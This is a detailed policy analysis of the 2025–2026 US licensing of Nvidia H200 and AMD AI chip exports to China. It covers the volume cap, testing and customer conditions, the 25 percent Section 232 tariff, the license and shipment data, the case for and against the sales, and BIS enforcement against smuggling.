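CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85 percent of them to US customers, which would allow 850,000 for China. Including AMD's MI325X raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That was more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026, the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. If BIS also licensed the H100 and every other newly eligible chip, the total would reach 2.3 million. These figures are rough because CNAS inferred the H200's share of Nvidia's sales from the chip's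 launch date and the American share from estimates of where the world's AI computing power was located.

BIS could check much of the cap using Nvidia's sales records and US export filings, but these may not show where a chip ended up. Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by where the direct customer is headquartered, and notes that the final customer and shipping destination may differ. For example, an American cloud company might install its H200s in Malaysia, and those should not count as US use. Smuggling could even raise the cap. If a smuggler bought two H200s in the United States, supposedly for use there, and sent them to China, the two recorded American sales would allow one more licensed export.

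### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, built-in memory and speed of connections to other chips are no higher than declared in the application. The rule's introduction allows the laboratory to test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and must not be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. It cannot own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the export beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose case-by-case review until they find another. The exporter chooses the laboratory, so the laboratory has some incentive to please it, but BIS could test a few chips itself to check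 the results.

This condition is the easiest to verify because it concerns a physical product in the United States. It addresses the real but limited risk that an exporter might ship a more powerful chip than it declared. Testing the chip cannot show who will use it in China.

The government has also described the test as broader than the regulation requires. The White House spoke of a "security review", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says testing will verify the product's "performance and security". The regulation requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's "technical capabilities and functions", but it specifies only performance measurements and doesn't require the laboratory to look for security flaws or tampering.

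### Conditions on the Chinese customer

The remaining conditions concern who will use the chips, and the exporter has to rely on its customer for this information. The exporter must obtain and send BIS a description of the customer's screening procedures, which are meant to stop prohibited users from renting the chips remotely. It must also describe the physical security at the customer's site. BIS can judge from the description whether the procedures look adequate. To learn whether the customer follows them, officials would need to inspect the data center or its records, which they can do in China only if Beijing permits it.

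Because a company can rent a chip's computing power without possessing the chip, the rule requires the exporter to give BIS a list of the intended cloud users that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. BIS can compare those names with its blacklists and ask the intelligence agencies about them. But the list covers only users the customer expects at the time of the application, and a large cloud company takes on new users every day. The list also won't reveal a prohibited user that rents through a harmless-looking company.

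If the customer offers cloud services, the exporter must verify two further promises. The first is that, unless BIS agrees, the customer and its cloud users will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere. The second is that the customer and its cloud users will not give military and other prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would forbid Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS could easily detect publication but would find it much harder to prove which chips had trained the model.

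The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List, and listed companies and military users may not have remote access to the chips. BIS can check the named buyer against the list and intelligence reports, but it is less able to track the chips after delivery.

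CNAS considers the safeguards on users "almost entirely unenforceable". Its main example of evasion is Huawei, which likely used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS also doubts that a company such as Alibaba would report a customer to Washington against the Communist Party's wishes, since Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. Even honest reporting may do little to separate military from civilian users. CNAS cites research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

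These objections are strong against the conditions on use, but "unenforceable" goes too far as a description of the whole package. BIS can check the test results and most of the volume figures without Chinese help. It can also refuse an application that names a suspicious customer, and case-by-case review lets it be as strict as it likes. Some evidence suggests BIS was under pressure to be lenient. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

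### The 25 percent tariff

Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes a 25 percent duty on two narrow groups of chips and on products that contain them. The first group, which includes the H200, has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

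Most such chips can enter the United States without paying. The proclamation exempts those for large American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add further exemptions. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that chips staying in the country are unlikely to owe the duty. China-bound chips have no exemption, and BIS's testing requirement forces them to enter. The sequence for a licensed H200 is therefore:

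1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays the duty.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter sends BIS the test certificate and ships the chips to China.

Ordinarily, a company that imports goods and then exports them can reclaim nearly all of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out. Companies can also usually avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory, and exporting them from there. But BIS requires the laboratory to do its testing inside the customs territory, which appears to prevent this.

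This is formally an ordinary import tariff. The duty is due when the chip arrives from Taiwan, and the customs service collects it. The law behind it authorizes duties, unlike the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 does not allow the president to impose tariffs. An American factory could make the same chips and export them without owing the duty.

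Critics say that the government is charging for exports under another name. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, called the tariff an apparent "constitutional workaround". Dong argues that the separation between the license and the payment is "formal, not functional", because the government has only moved collection from the licensing office to customs. Trump's statement that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value" supports this reading. So does the timing, since the commerce secretary did not send Trump the report that justified the tariff until December 22, two weeks after Trump had announced the percentage.

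The objection, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, is that Section 232 allows tariffs that adjust imports, while here the administration may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders can reply that some chips for domestic use might also owe the duty. The proclamation's wording slightly supports this, because its data center exemption covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and a smaller data center would have to qualify under another exemption. Defenders can also say that the tariff encourages companies to manufacture in the United States, though taxing only two chips, and mainly when they are on their way to China, would be an odd way to do that.

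Routing H200s through the United States solved a legal problem with the H20 arrangement by giving the government an import to tax. But H200s, unlike H20s, then have to be exported from an American state, which Dong thinks strengthens the objection under the Export Clause.

### A worked example: 100,000 H200s

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each Chinese company's licensed allowance is understood to be about 100,000 H200s at most. Based on CNAS's estimate of 1.7 million H200s sold for use in the United States, the cap on sales to China is 850,000. A sale of 100,000 would take up just under 12 percent of the cap, so only eight companies could buy that many each. If the American share of sales were 70 percent instead of 85, the cap would be 700,000, and only seven could.

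The duty depends on the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. Customs normally uses the price in the sale that brought the goods into the country. If Nvidia imports the chips from its contract manufacturers, that price could be closer to the cost of production. Neither the import value nor the sale price is public for these shipments, so the table uses an assumed sale price of $30,000 per chip, or $3 billion in total, and three possible import values.

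| Assumed import value per chip | Import value of the shipment | Duty at 25 percent | Duty as a share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 billion | $250 million | 8.3 percent |
| $20,000 | $2 billion | $500 million | 16.7 percent |
| $30,000 | $3 billion | $750 million | 25 percent |

The government would receive a quarter of Nvidia's revenue only in the last case. CNAS and others have described the arrangement this way, but the actual share could be much smaller if the import value is low. It could also be larger if the chips arrive inside complete servers, because the duty applies to the whole server.

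The importer initially pays the tariff, and Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) explains that Nvidia must pay before it sells the chips in China. Nvidia counts tariffs among its costs of revenue. Whether it ultimately bears the cost depends on its bargaining power. In the middle case, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $5,000, or about 17 percent, to keep its income per chip unchanged. In the last case, if the import value rose along with the price, Nvidia would need to charge $40,000, because a quarter of any increase would also go to customs.

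If Nvidia absorbed the duty instead, its taxable profit would fall. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a $500 million duty could reduce its income tax by up to $105 million, leaving the Treasury with a net gain of about $395 million.

Nvidia also risks paying the duty on chips that China turns away, unless its contract passes that risk to the customer. The duty is due before the chips reach China, and the importer cannot reclaim it on export. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that H200s could not enter the country. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its February 2026 annual report, confirms that the tariff would apply to every H200 shipped under its new license and says that the company did not yet know whether China would allow any imports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia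 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports", so the duty collected by then was probably small.

### The conditions against the plan's goals

The rule's customer screening and list of remote users would be useful in an enforcement program because, like the AI Action Plan's enforcement passage, they are meant to keep chips away from dangerous users. The list could be particularly valuable to the joint effort with the intelligence agencies that the White House recommended, because it would give officials the names of Chinese organizations that planned to rent the chips. The plan's chip recommendations didn't include such a list.

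But the rule imposes these conditions only on companies that apply for a license to sell to China. Smugglers don't apply, so they never have to submit a list of cloud users. When BIS presumed denial for all such sales, it had little need to know a Chinese data center's screening procedures, because few chips could legally go there. The conditions make the new sales less dangerous, which is worthwhile if the sales are going ahead, but they do little to stop the diversion the plan was concerned with. The tariff does nothing to stop diversion either, and may slightly increase demand for smuggled chips by making legal ones more expensive.

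The rule also leaves out the plan's most specific enforcement idea, which BIS could have adopted by requiring licensed chips to report their location. CNAS recommended this requirement as a partial remedy for diversion and noted that Nvidia had reportedly developed technology that could begin to meet it. Officials had unusual leverage over Nvidia then because the company wanted the licenses. They may have worried that Chinese buyers would refuse such chips, because Beijing had summoned Nvidia only months earlier over suspected tracking features in the H20.

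## H200 licenses, shipments and the dispute over selling

The US government licensed far more H200s for China than the Chinese government let in. From December 2025 through May 2026, BIS approved exports of almost 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. By mid-July Nvidia had shipped very few H200s to China, and in November it stopped shipping them.

### What BIS approved

By May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne reported in July that BIS had since approved Nvidia and AMD chips for a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and for two other firms.

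The quantities stayed secret for longer. License applications are confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give them to the leaders of certain congressional committees on request. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, senior Democrats in the House and Senate, invoked that power over the planned chip sales (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*). In July Kessler, the head of BIS, said Congress had a confidential list of the applications. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the same law to publish license data (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

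BIS approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, or about 26 percent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The search company Baidu got approval for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Earlier reports said no company could buy more than 100,000, so either the limit was looser than reported or BIS counted Tencent's subsidiaries separately.

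The total of 880,000 is close to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s that CNAS had estimated the January rule's volume cap would permit. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate was rough and the cap rises as US sales grow. But it suggests that BIS approved most of what its cap permitted. If so, the cap may explain much of the gap between 3.4 million and 880,000, and doubts about particular buyers may explain less.

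### Beijing's limits and the first deliveries

Chinese customs officials were reportedly turning H200s away in January 2026. In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities. The chips were to be used for training models, and Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

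Kessler testified on July 14 that shipments had begun but amounted to "very few" chips. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this assessment covered both mainland China and Hong Kong. Including Hong Kong matters because most of the chips later turned up there. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies had taken deliveries by August. By then, Beijing was granting import licenses case by case, and James reports that it required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

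That requirement left Chinese buyers with few places to put the chips. BIS still presumed it would deny licenses for their data centers in countries such as Malaysia, but apparently not in Hong Kong. Hong Kong was therefore almost the only place acceptable to both governments, but it lacked the electricity to run 600,000 chips. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so that many chips would need roughly 765 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a mid-sized power station.

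Reuters reported on November 6 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the figure to two unnamed people. One person said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Three people said that small quantities had also entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

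On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had just replaced Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. This was the first substantial sales figure. Nvidia was no longer shipping the products and had left them out of its forecast.

### Reconciling the figures

These numbers count different things, and some of them come from much better sources than others.

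| What the figure counts | Chips | Date or period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested for export | More than 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 | License records |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 | License records |
| Held in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 | Two unnamed people |
| Beijing's expected total approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 | Press report |
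| Sold by Nvidia | About 60,000 to 120,000 | Quarter ended October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion at $20,000 to $40,000 each |
| Obtained by several large companies | About 10,000 each | Months before November 2026 | One unnamed person |

Kessler's testimony is consistent with Nvidia's revenue because the quarter began almost two weeks after he testified. The license approvals are consistent with both because a license permits a sale without requiring one.

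Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips the $2.4 billion covers. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would cover 80,000. The number would be higher if the total includes many of the cheaper H20s, which are also Hopper chips, and lower if Nvidia charged more. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October university procurement result that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000, though that price probably included a reseller's margin. An estimate of 80,000 would fit a handful of companies with 10,000 chips each, plus some smaller buyers.

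The Hong Kong stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips that quarter, it would have received only $4,000 for each. Companies normally record a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia might still have owned most of the stock, for instance if its contracts depended on Chinese import permits. But the importer would already have owed the 25 percent duty. At an import value of $20,000 per chip, the duty on 600,000 would be $3 billion, more than Nvidia earned from all its licensed Hopper sales that quarter. It would be strange for Nvidia to spend that much on chips it had not yet sold.

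The timing also casts doubt on the reported stock of 600,000 H200s. If very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by mid-July, reaching that total by early November would have required shipments of more than 35,000 a week. Perhaps the sources counted chips that buyers had ordered but not received, or chips that server makers had bought and Nvidia had recorded elsewhere. A large stockpile is plausible given Beijing's import limits, but its size is uncertain. Nvidia's revenue is the firmest evidence of completed sales.

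### The reported pressure on license staff

The Commerce Department's handling of the licenses became a separate controversy in November, when The Information reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the report, in which two of the three sources said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

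Overruling another department isn't necessarily improper. The Defense, State and Energy departments can review license applications, and when they disagree, a Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee can decide against them, subject to appeal. But the report makes case-by-case review less reassuring. The January rule gives officials wide discretion to refuse a suspicious buyer, which helps only if they have the time and freedom to use it.

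Commerce did not address Kessler's conduct in the statement it gave Reuters that week about the license data. It said its approach followed the January rule, which "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips companies requested, which suggests that approval was not automatic. The pressure probably had little effect on deliveries, since BIS had already licensed several times as many chips as Beijing seemed willing to let in.

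### Who stopped the sales

Washington, Beijing and Nvidia each limited the sales at a different point. BIS capped them by approving fewer than 900,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested. From May onward, the main obstacle was Beijing. American licenses were available and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Chinese officials would not allow them to be imported in large numbers.

Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips to China altogether. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. A lack of BIS licenses does not seem to have been the cause, because the company later said it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses".

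Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to pause. It already had a large stock waiting in Hong Kong, and sending more chips would mean paying more duty on goods that might never enter the mainland. That doesn't fully explain why it gave up a business that had just brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter, so politics probably played a part. Huang had resigned the previous week amid a spy scandal, and BIS was tightening its rules on other chip exports. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

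### The case for selling

Huang was the best-known advocate of selling. Caputo and Curi report in *Scoop* (2026) that he had largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling less powerful chips served national security by keeping China dependent on the United States and discouraging it from developing its own chips. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

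This can work only if Chinese companies are free to choose American chips, and Beijing restricted their choice. It allowed imports of H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. China could then use American chips to fill a gap while its own chipmakers kept a protected market in which to improve. Critics of the sales had long warned that China would buy only until it no longer needed to, and Beijing's import policy fits that warning well.

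Huang's supporters can point out that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, and that Chinese developers evidently had not abandoned the software that runs on them. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

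But those orders also weaken the case for selling the H200. If Nvidia can keep Chinese developers on its software by selling weaker cards, selling a much stronger chip as well does little to increase their dependence on the United States. The high prices also weaken the argument that H200 sales hold back Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, because when computing power is that scarce, those companies can probably sell nearly everything they make. H200 sales could take customers from them later, once they can produce enough to meet demand, but by then Beijing could block American chips again.

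Defenders of the sales also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter are substantial, but they are about 4 percent of even the $57 billion in total revenue that Nvidia had in the same quarter a year earlier. The net gain was smaller if Nvidia could have sold the chips, or the manufacturing capacity behind them, to customers elsewhere, and CNAS's evidence of severe shortages suggests that it often could have. The argument is stronger for chips that Nvidia had already made and American buyers no longer wanted, since selling those in China would bring in money without taking chips from other customers.

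The Treasury also gained from the sales. If the chips' import value was between a third and all of their sale price, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be between $200 million and $600 million. That is a tiny amount in the federal budget, but the government received nothing from Nvidia's H20 sales.

Trade leverage may have mattered more to the administration. Trump opened the way for H200 sales after a summit and trade talks with Xi, and some officials believed that reversing the decision would have harmful consequences. When Trump's advisers argued in November for curbs on companies suspected of diverting chips, Lutnick warned that these would "start a trade war with China", according to Caputo and Curi. Others replied that China was already doing what Lutnick feared.

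Permission to buy H200s is useful leverage only if Beijing values it. Chinese companies clearly valued it, but their government acted as if it could wait. The H20 license had at least been linked to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. The administration has not publicly named a similar concession for the H200. It may have received something less visible, such as restraint on Chinese export controls, but outsiders cannot assess an undisclosed benefit. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". This is also an objection in principle, that if the controls protect national security, trading them away defeats their purpose. Defenders would answer that governments routinely trade one security interest for another.

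### The case against selling

The most direct objection is that the chips add to China's capacity to train AI models. Estimates of how much they add depend on which of the disputed figures one uses. For comparison, CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. For simplicity, this comparison treats every approved chip as an H200, although AMD's is about a third more powerful.

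| If China received | Chips | Share of China's expected 2026 production |
|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia sold in the quarter, at $30,000 each | 80,000 | 21 percent |
| The most Beijing was reportedly considering | 200,000 | 51 percent |
| The reported Hong Kong stock | 600,000 | 154 percent |
| Everything BIS approved through May | 879,868 | 226 percent |

Even the smallest of these is a noticeable addition. A single company's 10,000 H200s could do serious work. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a company ran 10,000 of them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their rated speed, a common level of efficiency, the total would be:

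$$10{,}000 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Leading developers now use far more, so 10,000 H200s would not be enough on their own for a Chinese company to match them. But the chips would let it train strong models and run many experiments.

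In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), Mast argues that even a modest gain matters because "AI works to improve other AI", so a country that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the same hearing did not think China was about to overtake the United States, but all warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programs. Defenders of the sales can reply that if the American lead is large and growing, a limited supply of older chips should not erase it. That is a reasonable defense of selling 80,000 chips, but a much weaker defense of selling 880,000, which would have more than tripled the computing power China expected to gain from its own factories that year.

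The military objection is partly about who the buyers are. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. McGuire spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the 31 percent is their share of approvals, and nobody has published their share of deliveries.

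Two points partly answer McGuire's criticism. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list also mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not bar a company from receiving American exports. The January rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, but it does not exclude companies merely for being on the Pentagon's list, so BIS could license chips for them without breaking its own rule. This answers the legal objection but not the practical one, which is that BIS approved chips for companies that another part of the US government thought had helped the Chinese military. Some of those companies were already on the Pentagon's list when BIS cleared their licenses.

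In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Mast also claimed that advanced chips are behind everything that happens in today's wars, including the one in Ukraine. This is an exaggeration, because many battlefield systems run on small, cheap chips that have little in common with an H200. A military would more plausibly use H200s in data centers to train models, analyze intelligence or simulate weapons. There is no public evidence that the Chinese military has used a licensed H200, but the first licensed chips arrived only around the middle of 2026, and the United States has few ways to find out whether the military is using them.

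The remaining objection is that the sales weaken Washington's case to allies. In the AI Action Plan, the administration asks allies to forgo sales to China that American companies are barred from making. A Dutch or Japanese official could reasonably ask why they should when Washington is licensing hundreds of thousands of AI chips. American officials can answer that they mostly want allies to restrict chipmaking machines, which would let China produce chips for years, whereas an H200 is a single chip that will become obsolete. That distinction has merit, but it is harder to defend when the licensed imports could exceed what China's machines produce in a year.

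### What the outcome means for the policy

BIS approved more than twice the computing power that CNAS expected China to make for itself in 2026, but Chinese officials kept most of it out for their own reasons. The low number of deliveries therefore doesn't show that the licensing policy was cautious. If Beijing had welcomed the chips, the same licenses could have produced a result much closer to the bottom row of the table. Kessler accurately described exports as "trivial" in July, but within about three months Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips.

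For the same reason, critics should not count all 879,868 approvals as chips China gained. Completed sales under the policy probably gave China tens of thousands of H200s, perhaps somewhat more than 100,000. These sales still run against the plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced computing power, but on a much smaller scale than the license data suggest.

The chips already in Hong Kong could change that assessment. Nvidia's halt on new shipments does not bring them back to the United States, and Beijing could admit them whenever it chooses. BIS could revoke the licenses, but it would have trouble enforcing this in Hong Kong unless Nvidia or another cooperative company still owned the chips.

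## Inspections, blacklistings and smuggling prosecutions since July 2025

Chinese buyers can also get Nvidia's chips without a license. US prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers as a front for customers in China. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. To counter diversion, the AI Action Plan proposed a joint effort with the intelligence agencies and, where the risk was high, more visits to check on exported chips. Since then BIS has imposed much larger fines, and prosecutors have brought bigger cases. But BIS added no companies to its blacklist for about a year, and it suspended a rule that would have made the blacklist harder to evade.

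### The effort with the intelligence agencies

The White House told Commerce to establish a "new effort" with the intelligence agencies, but the main public accounts of enforcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show no sign of it. In his July testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) listed penalties, an indictment and hiring plans, but no such program. The main text of the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* doesn't mention one either. That report covers the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, only ten weeks after the AI Action Plan came out, but it also describes enforcement cases as recent as March 2026.

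BIS's regulatory agenda set the end of September 2026 as the target date for carrying out the plan's export control provisions and formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). The repeal came in November. A joint effort with the intelligence agencies wouldn't need a regulation, though, so the agenda is little evidence of whether one exists.

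The FBI, which is part of the intelligence community, does work with BIS on individual smuggling cases, including the $2.5 billion server case. But the two agencies did so before the plan too, and building one prosecution isn't the worldwide effort to find diversion routes that the White House described. Commerce may be running such an effort in secret.

### End-use checks and the officers who make them

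BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an officer looks into the foreign buyer before BIS decides on the license application. In a post-shipment verification, an officer checks whether the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as promised.

In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), an amendment proposed by a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, puts the previous year's total at over 1,400 in 60 countries. The number rose by up to 31 percent, but almost all of fiscal year 2025 came before the plan. BIS has published no total for fiscal year 2026, which would show whether monitoring increased afterwards. In its annual report, BIS also doesn't say how many of the checks concerned AI chips rather than other goods it controls, such as aircraft parts or machine tools.

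Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-license checks, and BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025. BIS therefore decides the great majority of applications without a US official first visiting the buyer.

Export control officers, who are Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agents posted at American embassies and consulates, made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven positions: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. If eleven officers made all of those checks, each averaged almost 150 a year, or about three a week. The list has no post in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, though the Singapore office also handles Malaysia and Australia. The White House had singled out countries without an officer as places that might need more monitoring.

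It is unclear how many officers BIS has abroad now. In February 2026 Kamlager-Dove, in *RM Kamlager-Dove delivers opening remarks*, still counted 11. Five months later Kessler told Congress that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He may have included analysts or positions that were funded but not filled. However, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) describes the 40 additional posts in the same budget request as export control officers, which suggests that the existing 25 are officers too. If so, BIS more than doubled its presence abroad within a year of the plan, which would be the best evidence that it acted on the monitoring recommendation, though it has not said where the 14 additional officers are posted.

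Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that in June 2025, before the administration wrote the plan, Kessler asked for enough money to increase the overseas staff from 12 officers to 30. Congress has since raised the enforcement unit's funding from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in 2026, a 40 percent increase, although the White House had requested a 123 percent increase. For 2027 the White House asked for $301 million, which would raise the unit from 299 positions to 669. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* supports an increase for BIS.

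The unit needs more staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) says each agent was handling 26 cases and 19 leads. Kessler testified that the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". Officials asking for money have a reason to stress how little they have, but an agent with 26 cases has little time for the slow work of tracing shell companies across several countries.

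### The pause in Entity List additions

BIS added 142 parties to the Entity List in 2025, including companies that help develop high-performance computing in China. On November 23, 2026, it added seven more companies, among them Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to Reuters, as cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

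The Entity List is useful against diversion because BIS can list a company on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason for the November listings, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS didn't have to show that any chip had reached China. A listing also works against foreign companies whose managers American police can't arrest, and it warns every exporter at once, since they routinely check their customers against the list.

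Members of both parties complained about the pause at Kessler's hearing in July 2026. Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service, reports that critics took the pause as a sign that enforcement had given way to trade diplomacy with Beijing. The timing supports their view, because the pause began around when Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga also pressed Kessler about BIS guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

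Kessler measured success by enforcement rather than by the number of new rules and listings, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising* (2026). He had a point, since a smuggler can replace a blacklisted shell company in days, while a prison sentence is harder to get around. But BIS could have kept listing suspicious buyers in Southeast Asia while prosecutors pursued the people in the United States who supplied them.

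### The 50 percent ownership rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered only the company that BIS named. Exporters could generally treat its legally separate subsidiaries as unlisted, though the connection was a warning sign they had to look into. A listed company could therefore form a new subsidiary and buy through it.

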